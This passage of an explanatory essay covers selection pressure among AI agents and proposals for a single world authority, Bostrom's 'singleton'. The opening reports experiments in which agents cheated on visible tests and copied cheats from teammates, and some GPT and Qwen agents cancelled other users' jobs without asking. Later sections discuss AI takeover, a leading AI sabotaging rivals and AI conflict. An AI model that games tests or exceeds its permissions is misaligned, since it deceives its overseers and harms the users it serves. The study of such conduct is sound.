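The teammate's example explains only part of the difference between 7 and 94 per cent. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Increasing the number from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

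Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more, but only if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When they did, 20 per cent of the warned agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the warning came later.

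Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends on the task as well as the neighbours.

These agents were not competing, and no honest agent lost money or work to one that cheated, so this was not a multipolar trap. In a market, however, a company under pressure might be the first to cut corners, and companies under no pressure could then copy it.

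### One agent for everyone or one each?

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not.

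The single agent also outperformed teams that could exchange messages when the task was merging software changes before a deadline, finding urgent appointments in a full clinic, or arranging group meals and trips. When arranging meals and trips, it honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greedy use of the shared resource explains little of the experiment's result. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Others spent the budget on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, but runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

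Fairly simple changes often solved the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. These agents mostly failed to organise themselves. That is a more hopeful problem than the one facing Alexander's fish farmers, who each gained by polluting, so better instructions would not have helped them. But users with opposed interests might not agree on who should lead.

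### When successful agents multiply

Other experiments test selection directly, by letting successful strategies spread. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one agent can give some of its money to another, which receives twice that amount. All the agents grow richer if they all give, but each does better by keeping its own money. Donors can see how the recipient treated someone else. After twelve rounds, the poorer half of the twelve agents drop out, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

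Over ten generations, average wealth rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly among those running on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Cooperation among the Claude agents took off in only three of five runs, the ones in which agents gave away at least half their money, on average, in the first generation.

Selection may be only part of the reason generosity rose. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so some of the increase could have come from how Claude rewrites a strategy. Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group without selection to separate the two effects.

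Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models in the prisoner's dilemma, with each pair of agents playing 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies, and higher-earning strategies spread through a population of twelve agents. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and aggression in none. But when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, close to the 67 per cent expected by chance.

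Cooperation is harder to sustain in large, anonymous groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others who earned more. In one game, the group doubles every contribution and divides the total equally, so someone who contributes £1 gets back 50p in a group of four but only about 3p in a group of 64.

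In this game, groups of four scored 65 and groups of 64 scored 4, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best). In a game about overuse of a shared resource such as a forest, the scores were 91 and 15. Players could not talk or identify who had taken too much, whereas an agent in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment could punish a partner who betrayed it. That difference probably explains much of the contrast in results, and it fits Millidge's view that cooperation depends on being able to withdraw trust.

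### A market that selects for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did difficult arithmetic for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. This setup meets the conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks borrowed from Lewontin. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and received no feedback, so none could plan to exploit the market.

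One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, the average agent lost 215 a round and soon went bankrupt. By the last round, accuracy had reached 94 per cent, a level at which an agent gains 70 a round.

The other market had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. An agent that used 309 tokens, the initial average, lost 209 units a round and could last about five rounds, while one that used 160 lost 60 and could last about seventeen. Selection therefore favoured agents that wrote less, and some of the surviving instructions told the agent to be a silent calculator. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right.

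Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced agents at random. Accuracy drifted from 38 to 67 per cent, so rewording alone may have improved the instructions somewhat. One market ended significantly above 67 per cent and the other significantly below it, which shows that selection had an effect.

The second market is a small version of what Hanson and Bostrom feared. Nobody wanted wrong answers, but accuracy used resources and earned nothing, so it disappeared. The first market shows that the same process can improve a trait when someone checks for it and pays for it. Similarly, in the ten-agent tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), the three agents that chose the least harmful content took the top three places. The two most harmful agents had at least a quarter of their choices removed and finished last.

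### How much do these results say about whole economies?

A real customer would stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market is a better model of goods whose quality customers cannot easily judge, such as financial advice or the safety of a chemical plant. Economies contain many such goods, but they also have inspectors, courts and newspapers to check them. El and Zou point out that real users, unlike their simulated audience, can look things up and penalise fabrication.

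The simulations leave out features that could make outcomes worse, as well as features that could make them better. The simulated companies could not lobby for weaker rules, buy a rival or design their own successors, and the Production Web scenario depends on companies gaining that kind of power. It would be a mistake to extend a trend from 25 rounds of calculations to decades of economic history, whether the resulting prediction is optimistic or pessimistic.

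The experiments are better evidence on whether competition can make an AI disobey its instructions than on whether obedient AIs lose. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and Vaid told the agents not to cheat. The results support Critch's worry that alignment can weaken under pressure, but they don't answer Christiano's question of why an AI that really did serve its owners would fall behind.

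One test would be to let honest and dishonest models compete for the same customers over a long period, where customers can leave or sue and developers can retrain models that lose customers. The experiment by Willis and colleagues comes closest, since its simulated users could switch between models as well as instructions. In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions ended with 65 per cent of users in the contribution game and 80 per cent in a game about preventing a disaster, but those users had no court or regulator to turn to.

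Remedies need the same kind of test. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), AI firms undercut each other's prices until the market collapsed. A small model trained to keep prices stable prevented such a collapse, and its presence helped even competitors without that training. But as with Lo and Zhao's helpful AIs, the firm that stabilizes the market may not be the one that grows.

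## Why did the argument lead to proposals for a single world authority?

If a firm that steadies a market grows more slowly than firms that don't, somebody has to reward it or restrain the others. In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom asked who could do this for the whole of the future, and concluded that only a singleton could. His argument has six steps:

1. Left alone, competition may eliminate or sideline eudaemonic agents (conscious minds with interests beyond work).
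2. There are only two ways to prevent this. One is to stop their more competitive rivals from ever arising, and the other is to change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents can hold their own.
3. Nobody can stop every such rival from arising.
4. Free markets will not change the conditions by themselves.
5. A country that changes them alone will lose out to countries that don't.
6. So only a world order with a single decision-making power at the top can do it.

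Bostrom leaves the first step open and argues only about what would follow from it.

### Why not prevent the dangerous kinds of mind?

Checking copies against the original would catch errors, and engineers could encrypt a machine's design so that any random change would destroy the machine. But new kinds of mind also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. To prevent all of these, a society would have to forbid individual experiments and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

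Some people alive today would also upload themselves, make many copies and happily give up leisure to multiply. Nobody could ethically remove them from the population. Bostrom therefore gives prevention, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, only a supporting role.

There are ways to keep values from drifting. Before changing itself, an upload could authorise a trusted copy to undo any change the original would not have approved. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that their owners might reset them to an earlier state. Such methods could help a group keep its values, but they do nothing about a rival group that has other values or doesn't care whether its values drift, so the remaining option is to change the conditions of competition.

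### Taxing the efficient

Bostrom's main example of a policy is a tax on outsourcing mental work to unconscious modules, combined with a subsidy for minds that keep their functions whole. He prefers this to a ban, which would greatly reduce production. Under the tax, outsourcing would continue where it brought the greatest returns.

Suppose, with invented figures, that outsourcers and whole minds each own half of a country's wealth, and that the outsourcers' wealth grows by 7 per cent a year and the whole minds' by 5 per cent. After a century the outsourcers own 87 per cent of the total. If the government takes 1 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the whole minds, both groups' wealth grows by 6 per cent a year and their shares stay equal.

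Bostrom gives three reasons why protecting eudaemonic agents would require subsidies, and not just people's willingness to pay for what they want. That willingness is enough for holidays, so governments don't tax investment to make people take them.

The first is theft. Agents that grow faster may become strong enough to rob the others, either in a coup or by quietly getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect courts would not protect resources in space that nobody owns yet, and the faster agents would claim most of those.

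The second is that agents gradually lose their values. If one in a thousand eudaemonic agents became a pure growth-seeker each year and none ever turned back, only 37 per cent would still be eudaemonic after a thousand years.

The third is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay £100 to ensure that eudaemonic lives continue into the distant future, and a fund of £10 million would achieve it. If everyone paid £10, they would all be better off. But one person's £10 pays for only a millionth of the result, which is worth a hundredth of a penny to that person, so each person spends the money on something else.

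These are good reasons for having a government, but not for having a single world government, since each country can run its own courts, collect a tax and pay for a conservation fund. The case for a world authority depends on how countries interact.

### From one country to the world

Suppose wealth grows by 6 per cent a year in the country with the tax and by 7 per cent in an equally rich neighbour where everyone outsources. The neighbour will hold 72 per cent of their combined wealth after one century and 99 per cent after five. Bostrom adds that a country that sees this coming may abandon its tax long before its neighbour overtakes it. Among uploads, this could happen very quickly.

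The result depends heavily on how expensive the policy is. If the tax slowed growth by a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, the neighbour would have only 51 per cent of the total after five centuries. A country that fell behind might also be safe if defending territory is much easier than seizing it. So Bostrom's claim that a local power would lose holds if its policy is expensive and rivals can take what it owns, but neither condition is certain.

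The last step of the argument, from coordinated action to a single power, is the most doubtful. Assadi gives the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, as an example of strong coordination without a central government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each day every fisher moved along one spot, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way on a larger scale to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

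Whether this refutes Bostrom depends on what counts as a singleton, and his concept is very broad. His note on the term includes the case where all advanced cultures independently arrive at the same values, and a machine that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice it. LessWrong readers discussing Hanson and Shulman, under *Link: Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, agreed that even a monopolies commission would qualify if it could overcome any local challenge to its authority. With a concept this broad, the claim that only a singleton can control evolution is close to true by definition, because anything that reliably controlled it everywhere would be a singleton.

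The formal definition is stricter, because it requires supreme power over matters such as taxation and territory, which the agreement on CFCs gave to nobody. This leaves a middle ground in which independent countries bind one another on a few dangerous practices and compete on everything else, though its limits are unclear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt.

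Bostrom's argument gives good support to worldwide limits on some kinds of competition, but much less to a single world authority. Selection would continue wherever an agreement between countries left them free to compete, as Bostrom could point out, but not all competition threatens what people value. Two countries that had agreed to limit the copying of minds could still compete to make better films or medicines without harming anyone.

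Bostrom was cautious about politics. He treated the question of which policies make sense now as separate, and warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. But he thought a singleton would probably form eventually, because hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, nation states and international organisations, a trend towards a single order. Assadi observes that a simpler pattern suggests the opposite, since no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, one that survived for a million years would cover only a thousandth of that time.

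### Copies that police one another

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his 2014 book, where he considered what happens if no single power wins the transition to advanced AI. According to a reader's summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), a singleton could still form later if a second technological leap put one system far ahead, or if the powers united by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to share the resources of space.

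The chapter also discusses superorganisms, groups of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had already worked out the idea in detail. A superorganism could run a fresh copy of an alert worker for every short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Uploads who refused deletion could not match that output, and at subsistence wages they would soon lose their hardware.

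Enough people might accept deletion for this to start. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

The same method would keep officials loyal. A government could exhaustively test one saved mind, staff its police with copies of it, and replace each copy before its opinions had time to change. It could afford one officer for every other resident. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or, as Shulman points out, an appalling and permanent tyranny.

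Two countries that distrusted each other could also enforce a treaty by sending out inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The copies would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. All the inspectors would see the same data, and each could raise a public alarm without the others' consent. Their messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide military secrets in them. Regular resets would erase whatever the inspectors had learned about their hosts' defences. If more countries joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton.

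Shulman thinks uploads would want a single world authority in order to escape Malthusian competition, but by the time they formed one, selection might already have given them values that people today would find inhuman. He would therefore choose and test the earliest uploads for benevolence, since a later authority would inherit their character.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replying that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones, because different parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances and keeping their values the same takes a lot of resources. A superorganism that kept going back to one saved mind would also learn slowly. The copy that is best on average may be worse than a specialist at every job, and the specialists' knowledge may be hard to merge. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains.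 A copy could even agree, before its creation, that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running.

This is a strong reply to the idea that superorganisms would take over the economy. It has less force against the inspection teams, because they need only a limited number of trustworthy copies, all doing the same job. Contracts also work well within a country because courts enforce them, but countries often have no such court between them, and the inspectors would fill that gap.

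### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander reasons much as Bostrom does but proposes something far narrower. He thinks no single well-ordered country could keep its rivals out, so he puts all his hope in the Gardener, a superintelligence that shares human values and suppresses every competitor. He leaves out the treaties, alliances and moral codes that Bostrom included, because he does not believe anyone could hold a superintelligence to an agreement.

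This is why Alexander hoped for a sudden takeoff with one winner. He expected machines to design smarter machines, which would design smarter ones still, so fast that a single system might end up far ahead of the rest of civilisation. If several systems got there together, he thought humanity would be "super-doomed", because they would compete. People who work on AI safety usually fear one AI overtaking the whole world, but Alexander also saw it as the way out of this competition, provided that the AI was on humanity's side.

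That condition would be hard to meet. In the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams in a close race take fewer precautions, so a careless team could easily win a contest to build the Gardener.

There may also be no such winner. Millidge, who calls the one-winner future "AI monotheism" and a world of many AIs "AI polytheism", argued in January 2026 that monotheism is hard to reach, because the leader must double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose training a successor takes four months and the nearest rival is four months behind. The leader is then only one generation ahead, however long the race goes on. It would have to turn that lead into control of the world within months, perhaps by sabotaging its rivals' computers. Weaker rivals could also unite against it, as players do in multiplayer strategy games when one gets too strong.

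Millidge tentatively expects a lasting oligopoly of AIs, though an AI that could improve its own skills without retraining might advance much faster than today's companies do. He adds that many safety measures against a takeover by a bad AI would also stop a good one from disarming its rivals, so they make a world of many AIs more likely.

In a world of many AIs, people can learn from a flawed system and build a better one, an advantage that Alexander overlooked. A singleton's makers, by contrast, must get its values right at the first attempt. If attack is not much easier than defence, a large majority of well-behaved AIs could contain the rest, much as societies contain criminals. But learning from flawed systems helps only if the later ones are better, and Millidge accepts that competition might make them worse.

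### What if the ruler is bad, or merely stagnant?

Bostrom himself raised the main objection, that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Suppose every government has a one in ten chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. In a world of a hundred equally populous countries, about ten will become tyrannies. A world government will probably be fine, but there is a one in ten chance that everyone on Earth lives under a tyrant. The expected number of victims is the same, yet the second world is worse. When one country among many becomes a tyranny, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to places that are better run. Under a singleton there is nowhere else to go, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power forever.

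Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could guard against its own mistakes by keeping many different societies within it. This could reduce the risk of stagnation but not of tyranny, because a bad ruler would have no reason to do it.

Hanson worries more about stagnation. In a reply to Alexander's essay, he credited competition with everything that has gone right for life and for humans, and called it the only robust cure so far for the tendency of large systems to rot or destroy themselves. A single ruler might also forbid people to settle distant stars because it could not control them there. Hanson would gamble on an AI god only if he were quite sure that every other path led to almost nothing of value. He is not sure of that, because he thinks half a billion years of competition among animals with brains has produced lives that were, on average, worth living.

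The usual answer is that cheap copying and editable minds would change the conditions that made those lives good. But Hanson and Alexander also want different things. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate so much by text that most of them lose interest in music, and he doesn't find this terrible. Someone who can accept such changes has much less need for protection from competition.

Hanson proposes testing solutions on a small scale and letting the successful ones spread. This could work for incompatible hospital records, one of Alexander's complaints, because two hospitals can gain by sharing a system before others join. It would not work for the fish farms, where the first owner to install a filter loses money.

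### Can a singleton hold together?

Wolf Tivy's Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that a stable singleton is impossible. Armies, intelligence agencies and industries work together while an outside enemy threatens them. Without an enemy, each tries to free itself from the others, and the struggle destroys any value that does not help a faction win. A successful ruler also changes the world until the ideas behind the regime no longer fit it. Tivy thinks this has happened to the American idea of liberty.

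Tivy's other evidence is mathematical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years looking for a design for an AI that would provably keep its goals and stay united, and did not find one. Tivy links this failure to theorems, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

The political half of the case is stronger. Bostrom agrees that a singleton would have to prevent challenges from within, and he would use separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and perhaps ban the most dangerous kinds. For colonies too distant to police, he suggests giving the settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, and postponing settlement until engineers can do this reliably. Nobody has the technology for these plans, but the theorems don't show that the plans must fail. A system can be dependable without being able to prove that it is, like the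 systems people rely on when they use a bank.

Tivy ends by suggesting that the process of selection that created people may itself be good, and that they should trust it. Carlsmith's answer to admirers of competition who go this far is that siding with whatever wins means siding with it even when it puts people in prison camps.

Carlsmith is just as uneasy about the Gardener. He thinks Alexander ends up willing to risk a ruler like Stalin. People who deeply distrust nature and competition can easily come to want control of everything themselves, as would an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. Objecting only to that AI's choice of paperclips leaves out the usual suspicion of anyone who seeks total power. Societies developed checks and balances, individual rights and respect for different ways of life partly because of such rulers.

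He does not rule out that such power could be justified. He shares much of the fear of AI, and leaves open which dangers would justify which risks of tyranny. But his essay gives reason to compare Moloch with the Gardeners people might actually get, such as one that obeys whichever company or government built it first, as well as with an ideal Gardener.

### Lesser remedies

Treaties would leave power divided. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it believes are trying to build weapons. Assadi points out that it cannot use force. One proposal for stronger environmental treaties is that each country should deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it cheats. Such deposits could also back a treaty on AI. Rivals might build "treaty bots" together, robots that would keep enforcing an agreement after one side had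 changed its mind.

But they would have to trust the robots' software. Assadi recalls the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious code in programs that look harmless to experts. In 2015, entrants had to write software that checked whether an object was a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The winning program seemed to work, but it could accept an object that contained very little nuclear material. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. A programming language that allows formal proofs might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

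Limits on copying uploads would deal directly with the cause of falling wages. But the temptation to cheat would be great, because one hidden upload could become millions within two years, as in the example of the copied lawyer. That many copies would probably need a lot of hardware and electricity, so inspectors could look for large data centres instead of trying to count minds. This would work until a mind could run on very little of either.

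One advantage of property rights, which Hanson prefers, is that most countries already enforce them. But they don't help people who own nothing, or owners whose share of the world is shrinking. Bostrom would sometimes restrict these rights by limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own.

A minimal world authority could ban a short list of agents, such as those with power-maximising values, and leave everything else to countries and markets. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be roughly this limited. It could allow experiments freely because it could step in later if one became dangerous.

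Even an authority with a narrow task may have the power to do much more. Carlsmith raises this problem with the view of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. Yudkowsky gives the example of destroying all the world's advanced computer chips, as a rough measure of the power required and not as a plan. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do. Shulman's joint inspection teams would partly address this problem, because every party would have its own inspectors and its own alarm. The alarm would be useful only while several parties were still strong enough to act on it.

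## Did the framing turn researchers toward coordination and away from preventing AI conflict?

Parties strong enough to act on an inspector's warning are also strong enough to go to war with one another. Writers who fear competition mostly set this possibility aside. They ask what happens in a peaceful world where the fastest-growing agents win, and many answer that somebody must coordinate everyone else. Other researchers study how to make AI systems less likely to fight, threaten one another or carry out their threats. The popularity of the Moloch framing may be one reason few people have worked on this. Some authors' own writings show that the framing led them to call for coordination, but the evidence that it also held back work on conflict is weak.

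### A dispute worth 100

Suppose two blocs, each run by AI systems, claim a resource worth 100. If they go to war, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 in the fighting whether or not it wins. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each bloc, so both would do better under any agreement to split the resource that gives each more than 30.

The numbers come from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, who used them to show why wars are puzzling. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy something, so they ought to settle and save the expense. If bloc A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

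p − c_A and p + c_B

In the example, the range is between 0.3 and 0.7. Such a range always exists if both sides lose something by fighting, neither seeks risk, and they can divide the stake. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, because side payments or a lottery can divide things that look indivisible. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families.

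Even so, each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to lie about it. In the extreme case, both blocs are sure they would win. Each then values war at 80 and will accept nothing less, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

War can break out even when only one side has a secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A may have a hidden weapon. With the weapon, A would win a war 80 per cent of the time and would accept no less than 60. Without it, the odds are even and A would accept 30. B thinks there is a one in four chance that the weapon exists. If B offers 60, A accepts either way and B keeps 40. If B offers 30, A accepts three times out of four and B keeps 70. Otherwise they fight, and a war against the hidden weapon is worth nothing to B. The low offer earns B 52.5 on average, so B makes it and accepts a 25 per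 cent risk of war. A cannot prevent this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would make the same announcement if it didn't.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war today, but A is growing and would win nine times out of ten next year. A would promise B 40 permanently, since the remaining 60 is twice what A expects from a war now. But next year A could break its promise and demand at least 70. B would then get at most 30, and perhaps nothing, because it would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting at those odds. A war today is worth 30 to B, so B attacks now, although both blocs would prefer the deal if A could be held to it.

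Many scholars of international relations explain war by the lack of an authority above states that could stop them, which closely resembles the case for a singleton. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why states fail to find a bargain they would both prefer. An explanation must also identify which fact they cannot prove or which promise they cannot credibly make. This is encouraging for preventing wars between AIs, because a way to prove one fact or guarantee one promise may be much easier to build than a world government.

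### After the treaty

Suppose the blocs overcome these obstacles. They divide the resource equally, open their weapons programmes to each other's inspectors, and design their AI systems so that neither side can attack. Each bloc still spends part of its income on theatres, on care for the old, and on jobs for people whom machines could replace. The treaty does not protect this spending, so a bloc that cuts it and invests the money will outgrow the other, as Birch outgrew Alder, even if the peace holds. Even a perfect agreement to protect the spending, meanwhile, would not settle who owns the resource.

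The two problems need different remedies, but each can make the other worse. A bloc that keeps its theatres and falls behind is in the same position as B was when its rival was growing, and may prefer to fight while the odds are still even. Slowing the competition would then remove a reason for war. A bloc that fears attack also has a strong reason to cut everything that does not make it more powerful. Researchers who try to limit competition are therefore not necessarily neglecting conflict, but even if they succeeded completely, the blocs could still have information to hide from each other and be unable to keep their promises.

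### What Clifton proposed to study

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on these questions. The Effective Altruism Foundation published it in instalments in December 2019. It covers "cooperation failures" among powerful AI systems, or among people who rely on them. These failures include destructive wars, coercion and lasting traps like Alexander's polluted lake, so the agenda overlaps with Alexander's subject.

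Much of the agenda is about commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, unless the other driver has just done the same. AI systems might rush to commit themselves to threats for the same reason, and two that did so at once could both carry them out. Clifton asks whether letting AI systems watch each other closely would help. A country under observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. But throwing away the wheel is useful only if the other driver sees it, so openness might also encourage dangerous commitments.

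AI systems may be able to read each other's code, whereas people cannot read each other's minds. Clifton describes a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because any change makes the other program defect.

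The result is fragile because even a harmless difference between the programs would end the cooperation. The players also need to know that the code they read controls what happens. In Clifton's example, two robots make their moves by pressing buttons, and a robot's program might return "cooperate" while its arm presses the button for defecting.

Other parts of the agenda cover ways to settle disputes peacefully. Two countries that trusted the same war simulator could run it once and give the disputed territory to the simulated winner. In the dispute worth 100, each side could then expect 50 instead of 30. The loser would still have to honour the result, so the simulator addresses the information problem but not the commitment problem.

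The agenda also draws on a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about disputes in which each side's strength is secret but the costs of war are known. A peaceful settlement exists only if those costs are high enough, because the deal must satisfy each side even at its greatest possible strength. For example, two blocs might be dividing a resource worth 100, and either might be strong enough to expect victory 80 per cent of the time. If war costs each of them 20, both could insist on 60, which is more than the resource can provide. If war costs each of them 40, both would settle for 40, and a deal is possible. Lower costs of war, perhaps because machines fight in place of people, could therefore make peace harder to reach.

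Clifton's most unusual topic is the "surrogate goal", an idea from researchers Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld for making blackmail less harmful. Suppose a blackmailer might threaten to kill people unless an AI hands over some resource. The AI's owners could change it so that it also tries to prevent something harmless, such as the printing of a particular meaningless number, and responds to threats to print it as it would to threats against lives. If printing the number is slightly easier than killing, the blackmailer will threaten that instead. If the AI then refuses, the blackmailer prints the number instead of killing people. For this to work, the blackmailer has to believe that the new goal is real, and the AI must remain as willing to give in as it was before, or the blackmailer would go back to threatening people.

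These ideas are ways to avoid a fight, and they take the parties' goals largely as given. Selection changes which goals the parties have, so none of these ideas would have kept the theatres open.

### Bostrom's "Detour"

Bostrom had come close to these questions fifteen years earlier. In "Detour", a short section of his 2004 paper, he asks what would happen if advanced minds began to steal from one another or fight over resources. He doubts that the eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and have interests beyond work, would all end up on one side. He thinks alliances would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents and shift over time.

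Bostrom thinks it is far from clear that eudaemonic agents would die out for being less efficient, as a plant would, because advanced minds could make deals that plants cannot. They might scan one another's motives and bind themselves permanently to an alliance, in a way that others could check. When war broke out, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win, and they would stay safe because none of its members could change sides afterwards.

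Bostrom then calls this a costly and risky detour, because the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton and it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war. The comparison between a singleton and a war makes sense, but it leaves out the possibility of a negotiated settlement. Minds that can bind themselves permanently, and prove it, no longer have Fearon's commitment problem. If they can scan one another's motives, they may also have fewer secrets. Such minds could often settle their disputes before any fighting started, without placing themselves under a single power. Bostrom mentions what a war would waste, including weapons, lives and chances to work together, but he does not ask how to make the bargaining succeed.

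Bostrom also took war seriously. The same paper names future nuclear arms races among the gravest dangers to humanity, but sets sudden disasters aside to study a slower kind of decline. He proposed a "singleton" as a remedy for both war and this slower decline, and his note on the term lists preventing dangerous arms races among its advantages.

Assadi divides the subject in a similar way. Nuclear war and pandemics also involve failures of collective action, but Assadi reserves the term "evolutionary future" for what uncontrolled competition might bring if humanity survives such dangers. The term also excludes any future that the most powerful actors could have agreed on by bargaining, which Assadi counts as chosen even if it fully satisfies none of them. On this definition, better bargaining is one way out of value erosion, and research on it helps with both coordination and preventing AI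 conflict.

### Nobody to negotiate with

Alexander's essay makes bargaining easier to overlook than Bostrom's paper does. His list of multipolar traps includes arms races, but he treats them mainly as a waste of money. He writes that large countries spend 5 to 30 per cent of their budgets on defence and that, since war has been mostly absent for fifty years, this only takes money from things like schools and hospitals. He does not discuss what makes an arms race end in war.

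Personifying the process as Moloch makes it easier to miss that the competitors could negotiate. Negotiation requires parties who want something and could settle for less, and a process has no goals. The owners of the fish farms do have goals and could negotiate with one another, as Ricón's proposed contract shows.

### Critch's cooperative mechanisms

The same fear of competition led Critch towards bargaining. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he uses his story of the Production Web to propose two kinds of remedy. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. Society could also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

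Critch describes preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. For example, if one child cuts a cake and another chooses the first slice, the cutter has an incentive to make the slices equal, even without generosity or a parent's supervision.

Mechanism design is also useful for preventing wars, since a rule that makes honesty advantageous would help blocs that are hiding their strength. Critch leaves much of the work to others, including finding out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what companies and the people they affect would need to see before they accepted a new mechanism as more cooperative than the present one.

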